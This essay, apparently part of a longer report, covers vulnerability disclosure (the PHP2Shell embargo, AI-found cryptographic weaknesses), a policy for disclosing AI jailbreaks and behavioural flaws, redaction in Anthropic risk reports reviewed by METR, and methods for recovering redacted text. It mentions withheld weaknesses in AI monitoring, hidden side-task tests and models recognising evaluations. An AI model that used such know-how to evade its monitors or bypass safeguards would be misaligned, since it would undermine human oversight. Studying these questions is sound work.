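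3. **Repair period.** The developer writes and tests a fix. It may give the fix early to companies that distribute the software, under an embargo, which is an agreement to stay silent until a set time.
4. **Publication.** The developer releases the fix with a description of the flaw and a public identifier, usually a CVE number. Users then have to install it.

The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once. Its supporters want users to know about the danger and developers to feel pressure to act. Coordinated disclosure keeps some of that pressure if the finder sets a deadline for publication.

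Publishing a software flaw speeds up both attacks and repairs. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets when flaws were fully disclosed than when disclosure was limited, although the total volume of attacks was no greater. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. Giving the maker a private repair period with a deadline is an attempt to speed up repairs without also speeding up attacks.

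Both studies predate AI tools that can find flaws and write attacks, which may have shortened the time attackers and defenders need. The newest evidence comes from individual cases, the largest being PHP.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites, and anyone can read its code. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, which supports Schneier's warning.

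A developer had seen the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team considered several repairs, but each threatened to break other software or cause new problems. The team made decisions by consensus, and its members could not agree on a repair. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

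On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported an attack that exploited the flaw. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The foundation made the repair its top priority, and the maintainers planned to publish it on 22 October.

The secret held until 20 October, two days before that date, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible had not known about any restrictions. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two further lapses. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, then shipped it before the agreed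 time. The foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not withstand scrutiny. The maintainers published a day early, on 21 October.

At least one attacker did not need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the flaw to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Amazon recorded the attempt on decoy servers it runs to attract hackers. The attacker may have heard about the flaw from someone inside the embargo or found it independently. Independent discovery is plausible because Calif and OpenAI had separately identified the same root cause.

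Mass activity began shortly after the release, as Mitra and Ransbotham's results would predict. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help build the attack and took full control of 25 servers. But at the end of October, Whittaker judged that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

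Systems stay vulnerable after a fix is published until their operators install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. Publication warned the owners of those systems, but it also gave attackers a flaw they can exploit for as long as the systems stay unpatched.

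The first repair was also incomplete. On 19 November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, and Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces one of them to an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. Another flaw allows a rough comparison with full disclosure. It became public two days after the October release, and Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that its fix was not due until mid-November. The maintainers took about four weeks to repair this public flaw and ten weeks for the private ones, but during those four weeks users were exposed to a flaw that attackers could read about. The flaws may also have differed in how hard they were to fix, so the comparison is weak evidence about speed.

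The embargo leaked but still mostly served its purpose, because the fix was nearly ready by then. Secrecy worked less well in the two years before August, when the maintainers knew about the problem privately, nobody outside was waiting to publish it, and they repaired nothing. A deadline might have forced them to choose between the competing repairs, although they finally acted because they had evidence that the attack worked.

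### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

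The first steps match coordinated disclosure, but developers cannot patch these weaknesses because they lie in the underlying mathematics. Users have to switch to other algorithms, and the companies recommend the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are based on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

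Because a safe replacement already exists, the companies could tell everyone what to do without revealing what is broken. In Swire's terms, they gave defenders much of the help and withheld most of what attackers would want. PHP's maintainers could not have helped defenders while withholding as much from attackers, because anyone who studies a software fix can learn where the flaw was.

The secrecy still hurt defenders, because an organisation that cannot replace all its cryptography at once needs to know which parts to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics and that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it. Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a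 significant threat", but in a separate notice it and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Outsiders also cannot check the December findings. They could check the July ones, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of AES. Anthropic gave details then because neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler attack, like the one on AES, needs experts to check it even when a computer-checked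 proof exists. Because the companies withheld the December methods, the public cannot do either kind of check.

The statement also gives no publication date. PHP's embargo had a planned end known to all participants, but the only dates here concern the companies' own migration. Open-ended secrecy is easier to defend when replacement takes years and an early release would expose everyone who has not finished. But it also lets the companies and officials decide when enough people have moved. The NSA, one of the agencies involved, collects foreign intelligence and so could gain from a weakness that others do not understand.

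Secrecy also cannot keep other people from looking. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Rivals learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Withholding the method gains time, and the value of that time depends on how much of the internet migrates before someone else succeeds.

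### Where AI models differ from software

Coordinated disclosure delays publication of a fault on the assumption that it will be repaired, but many faults in AI models have no foreseeable repair. A developer can block one prompt that makes a model deceive its users, but the model may still deceive them when someone words the request differently. In such cases, a fixed delay doesn't protect users, because they will be no safer when it ends.

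Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that deals with this by dividing flaws into two groups. One group, security vulnerabilities, consists of clearly defined flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. It includes a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that defeat a model's restrictions across many subjects. Transluce will generally tell the developer about these flaws first and publish within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a real effort. Difficult repairs can need the extension, since Calif's report to PHP would have reached the 60-day limit on 10 October, 11 days before the fix came out.

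For behavioural flaws such as deception, flattery and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance warning. It considers whether a fix is feasible and likely, and whether silence would protect the public or merely stop people from choosing a safer product. Secrecy about flattery, for example, has little benefit because the information is almost useless to attackers but quite useful to users.

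Flaws that are both dangerous and impossible to fix are the hardest to handle. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, so a method for extracting weapons instructions from them will keep working. Transluce may withhold the details of such a method indefinitely. For any flaw, it may also hold back some of its attack prompts to test later whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the published examples. A confidentiality agreement with a developer can override Transluce's policy altogether.

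Kerckhoffs' division between a public design and a secret key also fits AI models poorly. The parameters are part of the design, so by his rule their theft should do no harm, but a thief would get the whole product. The owner cannot replace the parameters as it would replace a key, because training new ones is expensive and the stolen copy would still work.

Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes between keeping something secret to stop attackers and keeping it secret to stay ahead of rivals. A company has both reasons to guard its model's parameters. Its reasons for withholding test results or the name of the person who approved a release are more likely to be commercial, even if it mentions security, because those facts would help an attacker very little.

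*Blueprints of Trust* proposes publishing a system's design but not its filter thresholds or bypass recipes. This fits Hall and colleagues' advice to assume that attackers know the design, and it also answers Byrden's complaint about all-or-nothing disclosure. Withholding the recipes is more useful than withholding the thresholds, however. Attackers can estimate the threshold of a public chatbot's filter by trial and error, so it will gradually become known. A working recipe saves them the whole search for a bypass, so it is worth withholding for as long as it works.

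The proposal also borrows the idea of public identifiers from software security. Each hazard would get one, similar to a CVE number, so that customers could see which flaws a developer had fixed. If a flaw had no fix, the developer would have to describe it in the document's section on limitations and known biases, without explaining how to exploit it. Customers need that entry more than the list of fixed flaws, because they have to guard against unfixed flaws themselves.

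## How is a document redacted so that it still informs the public?

An editor redacts a document by masking or removing some of its facts before publication, so that it can warn customers about a flaw without telling attackers how to exploit it.

Suppose an internal report on a benefits check contains this sentence: "Staff check every claim paid into an account less than 30 days old, and last year they wrongly delayed 4,100 of the 9,000 payments they checked." Fraudsters would want to know what triggers the check, while claimants would mostly want to know how often it wrongly delays payments. If an official blacks out the whole sentence, this protects the trigger but also hides an error rate of 46%. The official could instead replace only "less than 30 days old" with "[feature of the account withheld to prevent crime]", which reveals slightly more about the trigger but leaves the error rate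 visible.

Doing this across a long document takes six steps:

1. Decide in advance which reasons justify removing text.
2. Mark the smallest passage that meets one of those reasons.
3. Put a summary or a range in its place where possible.
4. Show readers where text is missing and why.
5. Keep the full version.
6. Have an outsider compare the two versions.

### Rules on what may come out

A fixed list of grounds for redaction makes it harder for an editor to remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. But the list offers little protection if the grounds are broad and the organisation alone decides whether they apply.

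The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets developers of the most advanced AI models redact the safety documents they have to publish where this is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed redactions on similar grounds and also to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

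Two European rules also let companies edit what they publish. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their safety documents when this is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish risk assessments and audit reports. In the United States, Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act covers records that government agencies compile for law enforcement.

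| Rule | Main grounds for removal | What the public learns about a gap | Who can see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, information controlled by law | No explanation required | State officials on request, except where federal law requires redaction |
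| EU code of practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No explanation required | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, harm to users | No explanation required | The national regulator and the Commission, with reasons |
| US Exemption 7(E) | Investigative techniques, and guidelines whose release would risk circumvention of the law | The amount removed and the exemption used, unless stating them would cause harm | A judge, if the requester sues |

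California's law gives the public the fullest explanation for redactions, but its redaction clause does not require the developer to show the full text to anyone. Under Article 42, regulators receive the complete report and the reasons for each removal, but the public receives neither. A rule that combined the two would let readers see why text was missing and let an authorised body check whether the reason was true.

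The rules also differ in how much risk they require to justify withholding information. A Californian developer may remove only what is "necessary", whereas a platform under Article 42 need only consider that publication "might" cause one of the listed harms. Exemption 7(E) protects guidelines if their disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a federal appeals court read this as a low bar, because an agency must show a reasonable expectation of risk, not that anyone would actually break the law. Courts disagree about whether the test also applies to investigative techniques. British authorities face a nominally stricter test, since they must show a real and significant risk of harm, but the DWP met it without evidence that any fraudster had used its data.

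A redacted passage may become important only after an accident, when investigators ask what the developer knew, so it matters how long the developer keeps the full text. California's five-year retention period could run out while a model is still in use. New York's original bill avoided this by requiring developers to keep the text for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

### Small cuts in Anthropic's early risk reports

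Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, show how these steps work at an AI company. For several of the reports, an outside reviewer has read the full text and commented on the redactions.

In its first such report, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, and text that would have revealed more commercial information than the benefit to the public justified. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. Of these two grounds, only the commercial one requires the company to weigh the public's interest.

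The reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the original and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the redacted text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

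The cuts were fairly small. They removed technical details about how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, along with the status of some internal research. METR found the cuts justified on balance and thought that disclosure would plausibly have helped competitors. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that the unmarked parts of the report matched the original without being able to check this themselves.

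METR found that readers needed more information about one set of redactions. Part of the case for low risk was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic had redacted the evidence for this. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given the reviewers an estimate of how much more effective computation it had used to train the newer model, but it kept the estimate secret. (Effective computation adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in method.) Readers now know what kind of evidence exists and who has seen it, but they still cannot judge whether the increase was small. A range, such as "less than tenfold" if that had been true, would have let them do so, though it would have given up some commercial secrecy.

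METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic said four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR judged that releasing any of the five passages would have done the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

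It had smaller objections to the labels and to the size of one cut. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. A reader without the original could not have found any of these faults. The labels also show that Anthropic made most of these cuts to prevent copying and only one to prevent attack or misuse.

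### Larger cuts in 2026

A redaction marker can show that text is missing but tell readers little else. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The entry doesn't give the appendix's subject, and readers can't work out its length from the list because the next appendix starts on the same page. A neutral title would have let readers judge whether the gap affected the part of the report they cared about.

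Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) withheld details of some weaknesses in how the company monitors its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company withheld them to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The blogger called this reasonable but also a notable gap in transparency.

Here Anthropic wants to keep details of the weaknesses from an AI model in training. Its mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, so keeping the details offline is safer than publishing them and relying on filters. But this also withholds the details from human readers, most of whom pose no such danger. Anthropic could tell those readers in general terms how serious the weaknesses are and when it expects to fix them, because a model would gain little from a severity rating or a date.

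The report also lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model parameters from theft. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so a thief learns little about where to attack. But the public has to treat all ten as possibly weaker than they sound. Marking the six controls would have removed that uncertainty for the public and for thieves. California's rule allows for this problem by requiring developers to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The report partly compensates by stating which kinds of attacker the protections as a whole are meant to stop.

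The most serious complaint about the August report concerns an incident that Anthropic removed completely. Anthropic had asked the Claude model reviewing the draft to look for excessive redaction as well. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this objection but still left the incident out. Anthropic said the review's other two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

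This is weak evidence that the cut was wrong. The review took 24 minutes and was done by a model of the kind being assessed, a conflict of interest disclosed in the review. Outsiders cannot check its judgement without reading the account of the incident. Still, the objection went against the company's decision, and the proposed remedy, an abstracted account, is a normal part of redaction. Such an account might state what kind of task the model had, whether it hid its actions, what harm followed and what the company changed, while omitting the names of systems and the exact method. If even that would help an adversary, Anthropic could have said so.

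### Gaps without a marker

Redaction applies only to text already in the document. An organisation that expects to publish a report can leave a damaging fact out of the draft, so that readers see no sign that anything is missing. California's law leaves room for this because the report a large developer must publish when it releases a model need only summarise the risk assessments and their results. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that would cover only some omissions.

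METR encountered this limit when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but some of the answers do not appear in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of them. In one case, METR questioned the report's account of why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. The public knows that the explanation satisfied METR but does not know what it was.

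METR itself published other answers, which revealed that an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them and that experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems. Learning about the methodological problems slightly reduced METR's worry about that ability, but made it suspect that other experiments in the report might have undetected faults. The five marked redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions, so the report's important gaps were elsewhere.

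Sometimes an evaluator can publish its questions but not the answers. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its review depended on, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's replies. Readers can see which facts the conclusion depends on and can ask the company about them, but they have to take METR's word that the replies were satisfactory.

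The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it" (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz had not expected the company to admit to so many mistakes, which is some reason to presume this. But a company could disclose many moderate failures and still leave out a severe one.

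An outside comparison reduces this uncertainty if the reviewer can request documents the report does not mention, checks the version the public will read, and can publish objections. Reports often change after review. METR (2026) separately reviewed the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and promised another review if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinions. For the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and readers could learn this only because the reviewers were free to disclose it.

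### The French family benefits code

France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, instead withheld whole versions of a system. The fund uses a statistical model to give each household a risk score, and a high score makes an inspection more likely. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code, and in 2023 it obtained and published code for two old versions, which the fund had used between 2010 and 2018. The fund refused to release the version then in use, arguing that people who knew the criteria could find ways round the checks.

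The old code showed which characteristics raised a score, including low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit. La Quadrature du Net could also use it to calculate scores for typical households and show how the model treated poorer claimants. If an official had released the current code with every variable masked, the public would have learned the form of the calculation but nothing about whom it affected.

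The fund's concern about gaming was only partly convincing. Few people would give up income or a job to avoid an inspection, so a claimant who wanted a lower score would usually have to lie about facts that the fund can often check elsewhere. The fund has also described the model as a way to find overpayments. Many of these come from honest mistakes, and people unaware of their mistake have no reason to evade a check. The criteria could be more useful to organised fraudsters who invent their circumstances.

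Releasing an old version works well only if it differs moderately from the new one. Fraudsters can learn most of the current criteria from the old code if the two are similar, but if they are very different, the public may spend its effort criticising a system that is no longer in use. The fund could have reduced the problem by publishing the kinds of variables it had added or dropped and the current model's error rates.

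### Recovering what was masked

Some redactions fail because the hidden text is still in the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages. Readers uncovered the text by copying the passages into another document. An editor can prevent this by deleting the words before drawing the bar and checking that they don't remain in the file's comments or earlier drafts.

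Properly deleted words can still leave clues. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan examined a declassified American intelligence briefing about Osama bin Laden with one word masked. They identified the font, measured the gap, and had a computer search a dictionary for words of the right width, which produced 1,530 candidates. The word before the gap was "an", so the missing word had to begin with a vowel sound, which left 346. Only seven made sense in the sentence, and the best fit was "Egyptian". Replacing the word with a label of standard length would have prevented the measurement from narrowing the candidates, but "an" would still have shown that the word began with a vowel sound.

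Redacted figures can be easier to recover than redacted words. Suppose an agency reports that a system wrongly stopped 1,000 payments, 420 of them to people under 30 and 380 to people aged 30 to 50, but masks the figure for people over 50. Anyone can subtract and get 200. To protect that figure, the agency would have to mask a second one or publish ranges.

An adversary can also combine clues from different documents. The tribunal in Hurfurt's case accepted that criminals could assemble harmless-looking fragments. But almost any fact could be such a fragment, so an operator could withhold everything if it didn't have to say what the fragments would reveal together. An authorised body can test the operator's claim by asking it, in private, which other facts an adversary would need and where they are available.

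Language models make it easier to search for fragments and to guess what fits a gap. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested this by asking models to name people whose identities had been masked. The models often succeeded with Wikipedia articles but struggled with Swiss court decisions. Famous people appear in training data far more than most litigants do, so the result suggests that recovery depends heavily on what else is public. The models were far weaker than today's and, unlike current ones, could not search the web, so their poor results on court decisions offer little reassurance now.

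A guess is most useful to an adversary who can check it. A fraudster who suspects that new bank accounts trigger a review can submit two claims and compare the results, whereas someone guessing at an unpublished incident inside an AI company usually has no such test. A model can also produce a fluent but false version of a missing passage, and if it spreads, the operator may be unable to deny it without revealing something about the real text.

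Editors can use the same method before release by giving the redacted draft and the related public documents to several language models and asking each to fill the gaps. If the models agree on the right answer, the editor can redact more of the text or accept that the fact is no longer secret, since the existing redaction would hide it only from people who had not tried to work it out.

### Removing too much

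An official who releases a harmful detail may be blamed for what follows, but few people will notice if the official removes a sentence that was safe to publish. Officials therefore have a reason to remove too much, and the public cannot tell how much was removed unnecessarily because it cannot see the removed text.

The best evidence on whether redactions were necessary comes from cases where someone later read or released the missing text. The DWP has not shown that fraud rose after it published the kind of fairness figures it had once redacted, although an increase caused by publication would be hard to detect. In the United States, people seeking a document's declassification can eventually appeal to an interagency panel, which has released at least some additional text from most of the documents it has decided. That record probably overstates how often agencies redact too much, since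 people appeal when they expect to win, but it shows that agencies often withhold text that other cleared officials consider safe to release.

METR, by contrast, reviewed the redactions in two Anthropic reports and objected to the extent of redaction in only one passage. Anthropic knew that an outsider would read the full text and comment publicly, which may have discouraged excessive cuts. Both reports also predate the August report, which had larger redactions.

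Redacting too much can also weaken the redactions that matter. If an organisation labels ordinary facts as dangerous, readers learn to distrust the label, and reviewers who see hundreds of trivial cuts have less time for the few that hide something important. METR's question about whether a gap affects any disagreement with the report helps reviewers focus on the cuts that could change a conclusion. In the 2025 report, the only such cut was the evidence on how Anthropic's models differed in capability, and METR got the company to add a partial summary for it.

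## How can an overseer be given sensitive material without its spreading?

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions only because it had read the passages Anthropic removed. While METR held the original report, those passages existed in two organisations, and a thief could target whichever had weaker security. Access control is meant to make such sharing safe.

### Six levels of access

An operator can give an overseer anything from a short summary to the system itself. The hypothetical benefits check that delays payments into new accounts illustrates the options in between.

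A summary would state that staff checked 9,000 payments last year and wrongly delayed 4,100 of them. The overseer can ask whether that error rate is acceptable, but has to trust the operator's count. If the summary leaked, it would embarrass the operator, but fraudsters would learn almost nothing from it.

An overseer with the full documents can compare the summary with what staff wrote at the time. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received existing internal materials as well as written answers and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are probably the hardest of these to slant, because staff mostly did not write them for an outsider. A leak does much more harm at this level, because the documents include the 30-day trigger and anyone who gets the file can forward it.

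Queries let the overseer test the system directly, for instance by submitting two invented claims that differ only in the age of the account. The results show how the system handles those inputs, but not why, or how it would handle others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a frontier AI model, shortly before release, misses dangers that arise while a company uses the model internally. Such testing also reveals little about the company's own monitoring, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. If someone steals the overseer's login, the operator can cancel it, but the thief can use the system until then.

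An inspector can work on the owner's premises, reading documents, running queries and watching staff. The inspector leaves with only notes and memories, which limits what can leak. But the owner decides what to show, so an inspector who doesn't know that a document exists may never ask for it.

Source code would show every rule in the benefits check, including any that the documents omit, provided the overseer confirms that the same code runs on real claims. It reveals less about a system that learned its behaviour from data, because that behaviour depends mostly on the parameters. Attackers could take their time searching leaked code for flaws, though the operator could repair any it found before they did.

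An overseer who holds the parameters can run a private copy, test it without the operator watching, examine its internal activity, and retrain it to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Few oversight bodies have the computing power to do this for the largest models. A leak of the parameters would also do the most damage. The owner of a small fraud-detection model could respond by retraining it, but the owner of a frontier model could not undo the loss.

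An overseer can often learn more from less sensitive material than from the most sensitive. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether the check treats older claimants worse needs its results broken down by age, which studying the parameters would not reveal.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds several of these levels into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, border control and public benefits.

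Providers enter most of the systems on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in a public database, with a short description of the data each system uses and how it works. Article 49(4) puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries in the secure section leave out that description, so even officials with access have to look elsewhere to learn how a police system works.

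Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. This access may be remote, subject to security safeguards. Under Article 74(13), an authority can see source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has exhausted the checks it can make with documents and data or found them insufficient. An annex to the Act lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify some systems before sale, see a system's parameters on much the same conditions.

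This order keeps most investigations away from the material that would do the most damage if it leaked. But an authority must find the documents inadequate before it can see the code that might prove them false. A provider whose documents are complete and consistent but inaccurate could therefore avoid detection, unless tests on the data exposed the mismatch.

Article 78(3) covers police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems. These authorities keep the technical documentation on their premises, but the supervisor may obtain a copy. Only supervisory staff with suitable security clearance may read the documentation or any copy of it. Once a copy leaves the premises, its safety depends on the supervisor's own security. Article 78 also requires supervisors to request only what they strictly need and to delete it afterwards.

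Most of this scheme is not yet operating. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 78 has applied since August 2025, but Articles 49(4) and 74(12) and (13) will have little effect until the first of these systems legally counts as high-risk. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to assess compliance, evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

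### Secure research settings

For decades, the US Census Bureau has given outside researchers confined access to confidential records on people and firms through research data centres at universities and other partner institutions. Talbert offers the centres as a model in The Regulatory Review and argues that qualified researchers escape some of the political pressures on agencies and have no reason to game the system.

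A researcher first submits a proposal explaining why the project needs confidential data. For records the bureau collects under its own confidentiality law, the project must also benefit the bureau's work. The researcher then passes a background check and swears a lifelong oath of secrecy.

The researcher works at a terminal that shows the data but cannot copy them. The records stay on the bureau's servers, and the researcher has no internet connection or memory stick to remove them with. The bureau now lets some projects connect from approved places outside the centres. To take out a table or a statistical result, the researcher applies for its release, and staff check whether it could identify a person or a firm, alone or combined with earlier releases. Anyone who discloses protected data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

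Output checks would be harder to run for AI oversight. A census official can count how many firms contributed to a figure and refuse to release it if there are too few, but no similar count shows whether a paragraph about a company's monitoring would help someone evade it. Vetting would also work less well if the company that owns the material did it, because a company that admitted only projects that benefit it would be choosing its own critics.

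Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator makes that choice instead of the owner. A researcher who wants internal data from one of the largest online platforms or search engines applies to the regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

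A Commission regulation from 2025 lets the regulator choose the form of access according to the risk. Some data can go to the researcher directly, while more sensitive data stay in a secure environment that logs who opened what. The sanctions are milder than at the Census Bureau. A researcher who breaks the conditions loses access and may be liable under data protection law, but Article 40 itself does not provide for prison sentences.

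### The study of US tax audits

Confined access has exposed a serious fault in at least one government algorithm. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not publish the formulas that help it choose which tax returns to audit, because people would use them to avoid audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a 2023 working paper by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues that was later published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, examined whom those formulas selected. The team included university researchers and Treasury economists, and used confidential records of about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

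The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it. They combined each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the person was Black. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- In the first, a taxpayer with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, and the researchers compare the two weighted audit rates.
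- In the second, they fit a straight line showing how the audit rate rises with the probability, and read off the difference between 0% and 100%.

Under certain conditions, the first method understates the true gap and the second overstates it, so the truth should lie between them. The team tested those conditions on voters in North Carolina, who report their own race when they register. By the two methods' estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

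Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Because Black claimants might have made more or larger errors, the researchers used audits that the IRS had assigned at random. These show how much tax people underpay whether or not a formula would have picked them. The researchers simulated other selection rules on this sample and found that choosing the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. The gap grew when the simulated rule was based on wrongly claimed credits instead of total underpayment, or was designed to avoid audits that find nothing.

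The IRS commissioner told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's own early findings supported the study's conclusion, and in September announced a large cut in audits of people claiming this credit and some others. The formulas stayed secret throughout. The researchers needed individual outcomes and a random sample, which they could study without learning how a taxpayer could escape an audit. However, they could not show exactly which line of the real formula caused the gap, and an independent team would need the same privileged access to repeat the work.

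### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the AI companies adopted a closer form of inspection using embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but, for security and commercial reasons, cannot publish everything relevant. It has therefore given a team from METR "employee-like access".

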